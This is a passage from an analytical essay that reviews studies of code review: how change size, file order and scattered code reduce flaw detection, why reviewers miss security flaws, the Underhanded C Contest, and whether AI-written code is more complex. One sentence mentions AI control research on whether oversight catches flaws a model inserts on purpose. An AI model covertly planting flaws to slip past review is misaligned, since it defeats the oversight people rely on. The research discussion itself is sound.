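Reviewers also tend to give more useful comments when they know the code. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, and about 67% by the third review of the same part. Reviewers who know a project well might therefore find more than 35% of the flaws in a large change, and they might lose less as changes grow. We can't tell from Baum's experiment, because none of the participants knew jEdit.

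### Spreading a change over more files

A change can be hard to review because it contains a lot of code or because the code is spread over many places. In practice, larger changes are usually also more spread out. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) partly separated the two factors in *First Come First Served* by keeping the code the same and moving a flaw from one end of the file list to the other.

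Their 106 participants reviewed a change of five short Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. Two of the files contained a flaw. In one, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In the other, one case of a `switch` lacked the `break` statement that should end it, so the program ran on into the next case and doubled the shipping cost for the United Kingdom. Roughly half of the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw the shipping file first and the discount file last.

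| Flaw | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount test | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount flaw were 64% lower when its file came last. These odds are the number of people who found the flaw divided by the number who didn't, and they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%. The difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance.

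Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two flaws take different amounts of thought to find. To notice the wrong discount test, a reviewer has to compare the function's description with the code. A missing `break` is a familiar pattern that people can recognise without understanding what the code is for, and one participant said they always look for it. If this is right, declining attention most reduces reviewers' chances of finding flaws that require working out what the code should do, but two flaws are too few to be sure.

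Attention did decline, with the first file visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. This happened in a change of at most 315 lines, which is within Smart Bear's limit of 400. Most participants (73%) said the position of the discount flaw had made no difference to whether they found it. Developers seem more worried when asked about their work in general. In a survey of 1,355 developers in *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), 64% were concerned that the alphabetical order in which most tools list files might make them miss bugs.

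The experiment shows that reviewers neglect the end of a list. They might not have found more if the same code had been in one file, since they could also neglect the end of a long file.

### Connecting distant pieces of code

Scatter could also make flaws harder to find by separating pieces of code that a reviewer has to compare. Six of the 22 flaws in the experiment by Baum and colleagues required such a comparison. With the swapped arguments, for example, each line looks fine until the reviewer compares the call with the function it calls. Reviewers found 76% of such flaws in the small change, 35% in change A and 21% in change B. For flaws visible in one place, the calculated averages were 50%, 35% and 41%. So detection fell more in the larger changes when reviewers had to compare separate pieces of code, although the small change contained only one flaw of that kind.

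A memory test supports this explanation. Forty-five of the participants tried to remember series of letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the flaws that involved several places in the code (a correlation of 0.24), but scores were unrelated to the number of other flaws found (−0.01). This makes sense if a reviewer has to keep one piece of code in mind while reading another. However, people with better memories did not always find these flaws, and the drop in their performance from the small change to the large ones was not noticeably smaller.

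Baum and colleagues also tested distance directly. They showed participants the same large changes in different orders, some of which kept related pieces together while others separated them. Each participant reviewed one large change in a better order and the other in a worse one. The median was 10.1 flaws found an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but the averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Several participants complained about the worse orders, and one described "pure code chaos". The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but had only 50, split among three comparisons, so they could have missed a real effect.

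Developers also often put two unrelated pieces of work into one change, which researchers call a tangled change. "Tangled" refers to the mix of purposes, and the code for each may be simple. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), Di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines in seven files of a small arcade game. The work gave one of the enemies new behaviour and reorganised the code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received it as one change and half as two.

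Splitting the change did not help reviewers find flaws. The researchers planted three flaws, so the reviewers in each group could have found 42 between them. The group with the single change found 20 and the group with two changes found 17, a difference that means little in a sample this small. Both groups took about the same time. The group with the single change raised more false alarms, six compared with one. For example, one reviewer wanted to fix a loop because its variable was "never used", although the program used it to count the repetitions. The group with two changes looked up the surrounding code more often, which may be how they avoided such mistakes.

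Seven false alarms are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for it, which makes a chance result more likely. Still, the experiment gives reason to be cautious about premise 5, the claim that removing excess complexity would restore detection. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code. A team that splits a 1,000-line change into five 200-line changes follows Smart Bear's rule, but its reviewers still have to read 1,000 lines.

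### What project histories add

Experiments on this scale can't cover changes with dozens of files, since hardly anyone would volunteer to review them. For *Does Order Matter?*, the largest study of real projects, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) collected 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each pull request changed at least two files and had passed review. The researchers labelled a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to change it did so in an edit whose description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash".

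About 57% of the analysed files received this label. The analysis covers only files that a later pull request changed again, so this figure is not the share of all reviewed files that contain a flaw. The share rose with a file's position in the list, from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for those in thirtieth, but the correlation between position and later bugs was close to zero (0.022).

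Even that small difference may not come from reviewers losing attention. Files appear in alphabetical order and their names reflect what they are for, so a file's position is partly related to its purpose. Only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison is partly between large and small changes. Rahman and colleagues did not control for how complex each file was or how often developers edited it, and both are known to predict bugs. They also can't be sure that the earlier reviewer could have seen the problem that was later fixed, because the fix might concern an older flaw or a new requirement. They describe their results as associations and don't claim that the order of files causes bugs.

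More than 60% of files in changes with two or three files had a later bug fix, compared with 35.1% in changes with ten files and more than 59% in changes with over 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them. That is possible, but the drop at ten files is suspiciously steep, given that the overall association between size and later bugs was weak. The drop may have more to do with the kind of work that involves ten files. For instance, many two-file changes could be quick repairs to fragile code, which would need repairing again however well somebody reviewed them. Rahman and colleagues advise against treating ten files as a target.

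Their evidence about comments looks more like a direct sign of tired reviewers. For each file added to a change, the odds that any particular file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, or about 60% over ten extra files. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from Java projects and found a similar pattern within changes. Files later in the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of edited lines and for test files, which tend to come last and attract few comments.

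However, comments are a weak sign that reviewers have found a file's flaws. A file may have no comments because it is correct, because a reviewer read it carefully and had no objections, or because nobody opened it. Ten comments on a file may all be about badly chosen names, while reviewers miss a flaw. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, files with a later bug fix had 17% higher odds of a comment than other files in changes of the same size, probably because difficult files attract both comments and bugs.

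The fall in comments per file has the same weakness as Smart Bear's density. A reviewer who always leaves four comments will comment on a smaller share of the files in a larger change, whether or not she misses more problems. Large changes also tend to contain files with trivial edits, such as one updated name, that need no comment.

Czerwonka and colleagues found that at Microsoft, the share of useful feedback falls as the number of files in a review grows, but the fall becomes noticeable only at about 20 changed files, a higher threshold than most of the advice suggests. The developers who wrote the changes judged which comments were useful. They may have counted comments about naming as useful, and they had no way to account for flaws that reviewers missed. Reviewers could therefore start missing more flaws well before 20 files without this measure showing it.

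### Size, scatter and tangled logic

The evidence for the premise is strongest for size. Baum's experiment compared the same kind of flaw in a small and a large change and found that detection roughly halved in the large one. The loss of attention in Fregnan's experiment suggests a possible cause. These results don't support a particular size limit. Baum and colleagues compared 31 lines with 233 and 490, so detection might decline steadily from the first line or drop somewhere in between. They also used code that the task needed. An AI model's padding might be easier to skim, in which case each line of it would reduce detection less.

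The premise is plausible but less certain for scatter. Reviewers pay less attention to files at the end of a list, and they seem to have particular trouble with flaws that involve several places in the code. But the two fairest tests, both small experiments that rearranged or divided the same code, found no clear effect on how many flaws people found. Neither experiment changed the code itself, so they don't show what happens when an author spreads a simple task over nine functions, as in the layered version of the delivery fee.

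The effect of tangled logic is the least tested. None of these researchers gave reviewers two versions of the same code, one plain and one with deeper nesting or more branches, and compared how often they found the same flaw. Baum and colleagues deliberately treated size and complexity as one factor because they usually rise together. Their large changes allow a rough comparison, since change B had less than half as many lines as change A but considerably more branching. The experienced reviewers found 35% of the flaws in each. The developers at the outsourcing company found 7.5% of the flaws in A and 2.4% in B, which might mean that branching is a bigger obstacle for people who seldom review code. But the ten flaws in B might equally have been harder to find than the nine in A.

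Research on program comprehension doesn't fill the gap, because branch counts predict understanding poorly and the experiments mostly asked people what code does, not what is wrong with it. Tangled logic could even help review if reviewers slow down when they see it or send the change back. None of these studies measured whether reviewers do either often enough to make up for the difficulty.

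## Flaws that reviewers miss in short and simple code

Reviewers can miss flaws even in simple code. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, they missed 41% of the flaws in the 31-line change. If simplifying the two large changes had made them as easy to review as that one, reviewers would still have missed about two in five flaws. Simpler code can therefore prevent only some of the misses, and how many depends on what else causes them.

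### Two vulnerabilities in almost the same code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, varied the flaw while keeping the code's complexity nearly constant. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change for managing employees' holidays. The change was about 140 lines long, well within Smart Bear's 200-line limit. Each participant received one of two versions at random, and both versions contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use.

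In one version, the program put an employee number supplied by the user straight into a database query. An attacker could change what the query did by entering a fragment of query language instead of a number. This is SQL injection, which textbooks explain with standard examples. In the other version, employees could buy extra days of holiday, but the code did not check that the number of days was positive. An employee who entered a negative number would be paid for those days.

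Both vulnerabilities come from trusting user input, and a simple check would fix either. A reviewer can recognise the first from a well-known attack, but she has to work out for herself how someone might exploit the second.

The researchers did not mention security before the first review. Afterwards they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

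| | SQL injection | Unchecked number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues conclude that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection in the first review. The sevenfold figure is a ratio of odds (52/28 compared with 14/52), and the detection rate was about three times as high.

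The two versions differed by eight lines, so complexity can hardly explain a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap between the small and large changes in Baum's experiment was 24 points. Braz and colleagues picked two vulnerabilities that they expected to differ, so their result doesn't show that the kind of flaw generally matters more than the size of the change. Still, most of these reviewers missed a serious flaw in a short change that was no harder to follow than the one in which most of the other group found a serious flaw.

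Carelessness doesn't explain it either. To check effort, the researchers added an ordinary bug to both versions, and about half of each group found it (49% and 56%). Those who did were not noticeably better at finding the vulnerability.

### What a warning changes

The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. Most of the 13 said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One said they had mainly been looking for good programming practices. They already knew about the vulnerability but had not thought to look for it. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

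Participants reread the code when they were warned, and no comparison group reread it without a warning, so some of the improvement might have come from rereading. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which suggests that rereading alone did little, although by then they were searching for something else.

A later experiment removed this difficulty by giving the instruction at the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 150 participants into four groups. One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to focus on security. Of those three, one also received a general checklist based on OWASP's, and another received a short checklist written for the change under review. The code used a cryptographic algorithm that attackers might break and contained an error message that revealed sensitive information.

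Asking people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find vulnerabilities, though this figure is probably another odds ratio. Neither checklist led to a significant further improvement, even though the short one covered the vulnerabilities in the change. The instruction was only one sentence long and required no change to the code.

A reminder to look for vulnerabilities may work less well in daily use. In an experiment the reminder is always justified, but most changes at work contain no vulnerability, and reviewers may stop noticing a reminder that appears on every change. Reviewers who concentrate on security might also overlook other kinds of flaws.

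### Knowledge and experience

Even people looking for vulnerabilities miss many of them. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a small content management system for websites. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. Nobody found all seven. Results varied widely between reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well.

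Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the variation may come from how readily people report a suspicion rather than how well they understand the code. Size may also have contributed to the misses, because a small application has much more code to read than a 140-line change.

Years of work don't necessarily teach a person about security, which could explain why experience didn't predict success. In the first experiment by Braz and colleagues, years of professional experience made no clear difference either. People did better if they reviewed code often or said they actively thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. The analysis included more than 20 variables for 146 people, so it could have missed weaker effects.

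*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports similar evidence from observing developers who worked with AI coding assistants. A developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical flaw in the permission rules that more senior participants had missed. A more experienced developer found further vulnerabilities by systematically questioning the code after it was written. These are individual cases, but the paper concludes from its interviews that the people who rely on AI most may be the least able to judge whether its code is secure.

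Knowledge also affects how much a team gains from adding reviewers. If a team picked reviewers at random from people like those in the first Braz experiment, it would need three for a better than 90% chance of finding the SQL injection (1 − 0.35³ is about 96%), and ten to pass 90% for the unchecked number of days. One test that tried to buy −1 days would take much less effort than ten reviews, provided somebody thought of writing it.

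### A contest for innocent-looking code

The flaws in these experiments resemble honest mistakes, but an author who wants a flaw to pass review can also try to make it look harmless. The Underhanded C Contest was set up to explore how harmless a flaw can be made to look. Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University, ran it from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each round set a simple data-processing task in C. According to the contest's *About* page, the code had to be "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" and yet secretly fail to do its job.

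The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* says the contest aims to identify such tactics and learn what makes them possible, in the hope of making software more secure. It also rejects the idea that the contest discredits open-source software, and concludes that programmers need more code review.

*The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014) promised more points for shorter and more readable programs, because "it is more impressive to hide a bug in short, readable code". Entrants also gained points if their flaw could pass for an honest mistake once discovered, and if the code still looked innocent in an editor with syntax highlighting.

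That reason shows that a reviewer can't trust code just because it is short and clear. But hiding a flaw in such code would be especially impressive only if it were harder, so Craver evidently agrees that length and poor readability help flaws get past reviewers. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, though it fits the experimental results on size.

The baffling programs of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC) are almost the opposite. The contest's stated goals include showing the value of clear code through negative examples. The programs are also short. The tentative *Rules* (2026) for the round due to open on 8 December 2026 limit the source code to 4,993 bytes. A team that limited only the length of a change would let such a program through.

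However, a reviewer could reject the change as unreadable without understanding it. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) excludes openly obfuscated code because its difficulty is already a reason not to trust the software. Complexity should therefore help a flaw most when it hinders the reviewer but isn't bad enough for her to send the change back. The layered delivery-fee calculator is in that range, since it looks orderly and many reviewers would accept it.

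### Possible, but how common?

A successful contest entry shows that someone can hide a flaw in innocent-looking code, but not how often reviewers would miss it. The judges knew that every entry was supposed to contain a flaw, and entrants had to send an explanation with their code. To measure the detection rate, the organisers would have had to mix the entries with harmless programs, give them to reviewers who didn't know which were which, and count the missed flaws.

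Entrants also had two or three months to prepare, and the published entries are a selection, because the website discusses mainly the winners and runners-up. Wheeler had asked for the complete set of entries but had not received it when he wrote his paper, so he could not tell how many of the attempts were any good.

A contest also can't show how many people who submit real changes try to deceive their reviewers. Wheeler mentions an attacker who tried and failed in 2003 to get a malicious change into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The change differed from harmless code by a single character, but one attempt isn't enough to estimate a rate. Researchers in AI control, a field that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are working against their users, have tested whether oversight catches flaws that a model inserts deliberately.

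### Defences that don't depend on the reviewer's eye

Wheeler wrote his analysis for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. He collected public examples of underhanded code and looked for ways to counter them. The measures he considers promising include:

- tools that put code into a standard layout
- editors that colour comments, names and numbers differently, and fonts in which similar characters are easy to tell apart
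- static analysis, which checks code without running it, including the warnings that some compilers give

Most of these would fit into an ordinary review process without much trouble. Wheeler noticed that many of the examples exploited mistakes that programmers make by accident, so the same tools should also catch some honest errors. He concludes that specialists need to review code in depth in highly technical fields such as cryptography. Readable code would not help a reviewer much there if she didn't know the mathematics.

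Colouring helps only if the reviewer notices it. Wheeler opened one example in his own editor and missed the subtle colour differences that should have alerted him. Compiler warnings are harder to overlook, and language designers can add new ones. The developers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, used the entries to a similar contest to find weaknesses in the language and improve its tools.

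Wheeler also tested a small set of countermeasures on the entries to the Obfuscated V Contest, a 2004 competition in which programmers wrote vote counters that secretly miscounted. He concluded that a fairly small number of simple countermeasures could significantly reduce the risk. However, he chose them after studying the same entries, so they may work less well on code he hadn't seen. He recommends examining more samples before anyone settles on a standard set.

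## Whether AI-written code is more complex than it needs to be

Published comparisons of AI-written and human-written code seem to contradict each other. In some, AI-written functions are about half as long as human ones and have fewer branches. In others, projects become much more complex after their developers adopt an AI coding tool. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A model that writes one function from a short description has no existing code to duplicate, so the result is little guide to what happens when an agent keeps adding to the same program.

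### Single functions

The largest comparisons cover single functions. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects with versions that three AI models wrote from each function's docstring, the short description programmers attach to it. The human functions averaged about 13 lines in both languages, while the models' averages ranged from 4.5 to 8.4. Average cyclomatic complexity was 3.5 to 4.0 for the human functions and 1.8 to 2.5 for the AI versions.

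In September 2026, Improta and colleagues published a larger comparison that added C to the two languages they had already studied, and they found the same pattern in all three.

| Average per function | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, Python | 12.8 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Lines, Java | 14.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Lines, C | 26.4 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
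| Cyclomatic complexity, Python | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, Java | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, C | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

These models are old. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the Python and Java functions (the first study used the April 2023 version), and gpt-oss-20B, released in August 2025, wrote the C functions. The technical reports for DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B date from 2024. Each model also answered a single prompt, whereas a current coding agent can search the project, run tests and revise its work.

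Shorter code is only usefully simpler if it does the same job. Suppose the docstring for the shop's fee function reads "Return the delivery fee for an order". It doesn't mention that orders of 50 euros or more get free delivery, so a model could write a shorter function that charges the wrong fee. Improta and colleagues think most of the gap comes from omissions like this, with the models leaving out error handling, edge cases and input checks. That is plausible, but they had no tests for the functions and couldn't confirm it. Their figures therefore don't show that the human versions contained unnecessary code or that the AI versions were free of it.

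Whether AI-written code is more or less complex than human code also depends on the task. Improta and colleagues cite work by Dou and others in which AI solutions to benchmark problems were shorter than the reference solutions but more complex. They also cite a study in which AI-written database queries were more complex than human ones under some prompts.

Even the compact functions had some excess structure. Pylint, a code-checking tool, gave about 64,000 warnings for classes with too few methods in DeepSeek-Coder's Python, a warning that was rare for human code. Such a class is often a wrapper around something a plain function could do, like the rule objects in the layered fee calculator. The usual metrics would not have found these wrappers. Among DeepSeek-Coder's Python functions of similar length, those with less nesting tended to have more structural warnings of this kind (a correlation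 of −0.32).

Another common warning concerned parameters that a function accepts but never uses. Pylint reported about 213,000 of them in Qwen's Python code and 27,000 in the human code. The prompt gave Qwen the list of parameters to accept, so an unused one may mean that the function does less than it should, rather than that its code is needlessly complex.

Low complexity did not make the code safe either. Cotroneo and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for insecure patterns, on every function. It flagged 5.6% of the human Python functions and between 5.7% and 8.0% of the models' functions. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the models'. The AI code had more high-risk flaws, such as ones that let an attacker run commands on the computer. These are automated warnings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The later study also found that,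 in C, human code had more severe problems than AI code did.

Complexity was not a strong predictor of defects either. In human-written Java, Improta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between cyclomatic complexity and the number of defects that a checking tool reported, but it fell to 0.13 when they controlled for the number of lines. Most of the apparent link reflected code length, since longer code has more places for something to go wrong.

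### Whole changes

Finding redundancy requires comparing a change with the rest of the project. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) does this for changes by people and AI agents.

The researchers first compared ordinary metrics across 3,858 changes to popular Python projects. Agents added an average of 23.78 lines and people 23.01, but these averages are apparently per edited file, not per change, so an agent that edited more files could still have added more code in total. Cyclomatic complexity was also similar. About 85% of the file edits in each group scored zero, and only 11 of roughly 22,300 scored 10 or more, six by people and five by agents. By these metrics alone, agents' code looks much the same as people's.

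The researchers then calculated a redundancy score for 617 changes to one project, crewAI, in four steps.

1. They listed the functions that the project already had and the functions that the change added, leaving out any that the author had only moved or renamed.
2. A model trained on code converted each function into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Functions that do similar things should get similar vectors, even if their wording differs.
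3. For each new function, they looked for the existing function with the most similar vector. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. The highest of these similarities became the score for the whole change.

In symbols, if F is the set of new functions, G the set of existing ones and v(f) the vector for function f, then

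redundancy score = max over f in F of [ max over g in G of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

If a change adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the change's redundancy score is 0.9. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because a single near-duplicate function can cause trouble later, when somebody fixes a mistake in the original and misses the copy.

The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that agents duplicated nearly twice as much code. The score is the maximum across a change's new functions, so a change with ten new functions has more chances of a high score than a change with one. Both averages are also surprisingly low, given that each new function is matched with the most similar one in the whole project. Perhaps many changes added no functions and counted as zero. If so, part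 of the gap could come from agents adding new functions more often, whether or not those functions duplicated anything.

Most of the difference lay between scores of 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may be related without doing the same job. The researchers checked ten results by hand, mainly to see whether they had mistaken moved code for new code, but they don't report how many high-scoring functions were real duplicates. The finding is consistent with the suspicion that agents overlook existing code, but testing a second project and having programmers judge a sample of matches would make the evidence much stronger.

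Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's changes more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers suspect that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, so they miss the redundancy.

The tone of a review comment doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed duplicated code. A reviewer who writes "We already have a function for this, please use it" has caught the problem in a neutral tone, while one who complains angrily about a variable name may have missed it. Reviewers might also be calmer with an agent because there is no colleague to be annoyed with. The emotion analysis covered all the Python projects, but the redundancy score covered only crewAI, and nobody checked whether reviewers had mentioned the duplicated functions.

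*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, October 2026) came closer by examining 92,042 reviewer comments on agents' changes in 2,034 projects. A program checked whether each comment named something that was already in the project but outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer recommended mentioning a different function, which was defined in a file the agent had not touched.

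About 6.5% of the comments named existing code in this way, and the true share is probably higher because the program missed many references. The odds that a comment did so rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a share of 5% to about 6.6%. Most of the rise seemed to occur between small and mid-sized projects. Farrag expected agents to need more of these comments as projects grew, because an agent works from the part of the project it has found. But people's changes in the same projects showed a similar pattern, and the study found no robust difference specific to agents.

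Reviewers sometimes bring up existing code, including on agents' changes. How often they miss it is unknown, because an unnoticed duplicate leaves no comment. Many of the comments are about conventions or where new code belongs, not duplication. Developers also opened many of the agents' changes from their own accounts, so someone who knew the project may have guided the agent or tidied its work before review.

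In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a detector that guesses whether AI wrote a piece of code, and looked for copies of the code it flagged in eight well-known projects. In most of the projects, more than 70% of the flagged code had copies at the level of whole files, but at the level of single functions the highest share was 34%. This is weak evidence about AI because the researchers had no record of who wrote what, and the share of code that the detector flagged fell between 2021 and 2025, while the use of AI was growing quickly. The detector may partly have been picking out repetitive code, especially as much of what it flagged was in tests.

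### Projects over time

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied what happened to open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They identified 806 such projects by their Cursor configuration files, which were mostly added between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. They used the matched projects and the months before adoption to estimate how each adopting project would have developed without Cursor.

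After adoption, the total cognitive complexity of a project's code was 41.6% higher than the estimate. (The paper's discussion section gives 25%, which doesn't match its results.) Cognitive complexity is added up over all the functions in a project, so a project that gains many simple functions also gains complexity. In a second model, with stronger controls for how the code had grown, the increase was about 9%. Most of the 41.6% therefore seems to come from projects having more code, and a smaller part from that code being more complex for its size.

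AI-written functions can therefore be short while AI-assisted projects become more complex. The two findings also concern different tools. Cursor's agent could edit dozens of files and build on the code in them.

He and colleagues conclude that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human-written code. The 9% is good evidence of some difference, and the complexity results were stronger among projects that used Cursor more heavily. But the projects may also have taken on harder features once they had an agent to help, and harder features need more branches. The researchers compared whole projects, not two solutions to the same task, so they can't tell how much of the extra complexity was unnecessary.

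They found no clear rise in duplicated lines, with an estimated increase of 7% that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't contradict the redundancy result from crewAI, because they counted duplicates with SonarQube, which usually ignores a repeated passage unless it has at least ten identical statements or 100 identical tokens in a row. It would not count a second date function that was worded differently.

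*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to observe this kind of growth directly. An agent writes a small program, then has to extend its own code each time it receives new requirements. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The agent never sees the tests, and nobody tells it how to organise the program.

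The researchers used two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that either repeat the structure of other lines in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the mass of the functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 2 × 4 = 8 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 160 / 240, or about 0.67.

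Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first step to 23.7 at the last. Some of that growth was unavoidable because the programs had to do more at each step, but the growth in one of the problems is harder to justify. Claude Opus 4.7 started that program with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last step, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library with a handwritten loop that repeated the same pair of branches for seven options, all of which a short helper function could have handled.

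Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. These projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while the agents' programs averaged 0.44 and 0.68. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average.

The comparison favours people in a few ways. The researchers based the 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the list probably misses some human habits. The human projects also do different jobs from the benchmark programs, and many are much larger. The claim that agents' code gets worse five to seven times as fast as people's is even less certain, because it compares one step of the benchmark with the gap between two randomly chosen points in a project's history, which may not involve similar amounts of work.

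The rise within each agent's own program doesn't depend on any of this. Verbosity grew almost entirely because repetition nearly doubled, while the density of the 137 patterns hardly changed. When an agent copies a block of code and edits the copy, it gets the new feature working but has two blocks to maintain at the next step.

### Newer models

The function-level finding doesn't seem to hold for newer models. Improta and colleagues gave 600 of their harder tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Defect counts were about the same (933 compared with 947), though Semgrep flagged vulnerabilities in 30% of Claude's functions and 23% of the human ones. If the older models wrote short code because they left things out, Claude may have left out less. These results don't suggest that it pads single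 functions.

In SlopCodeBench, progress depends on the developer.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

All 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested were above the human average on both measures. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over four versions, while Anthropic's stayed level or got slightly worse. Both companies have since released stronger models, and these figures can change quickly, as OpenAI's did. But Anthropic's results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will write tidier code.

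### What the usual metrics would catch

The best-documented kinds of unnecessary complexity are repeated code and overgrown functions in programs that agents extend repeatedly. Ordinary tools can catch much of this. A main function with a complexity of 92 is far above the cutoff of 10 that Orlanski and colleagues took from Radon, a popular code analysis tool. A tool that looks for repeated code would probably find the seven pairs of branches, but it has to check the whole function. A reviewer who sees only the latest change may see just one new pair, which looks consistent with the surrounding code because the function already has six.

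Redundancy with the rest of a project is less well documented, and the usual metrics barely detect it. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the same whether or not the project already has similar functions, and tools that search for identical text miss a function that does the same job with different code. A limit on complexity per function would also miss the needless classes in DeepSeek-Coder's functions, but the evidence for those classes comes mainly from one old model.

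There is little evidence that AI models generally write functions with more branches than people do. The older models wrote fewer, and the 9% increase in the Cursor projects may partly reflect harder tasks.

None of these studies measured unnecessary complexity, because none compared the AI's code with a simpler program that passed the same tests. SlopCodeBench has the tests for such a comparison, but no agent passed all of them on any problem, and the best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the steps. However, Orlanski and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers routinely removed redundant or unnecessary methods from agents' code. A reviewer who deletes a method and accepts the rest has, in effect, written the simpler program. These deletions suggest that at least some AI-written changes are more complex than they need to be, and that reviewers notice some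 of the excess before accepting the code.

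## How the volume of AI-written code uses up reviewers' time

A reviewer has to read a redundant method in an agent's change before deleting it. This adds to a workload that has already grown, because AI tools have increased the number of changes to review and, at many companies, their size. According to premise 3, the larger workload leaves reviewers less time for each change.

### The arithmetic of a review week

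The time a team needs for careful review is

hours needed = changes per week × hours per careful review

If that exceeds the hours its reviewers can spare, some changes have to wait, or reviewers read them less carefully.

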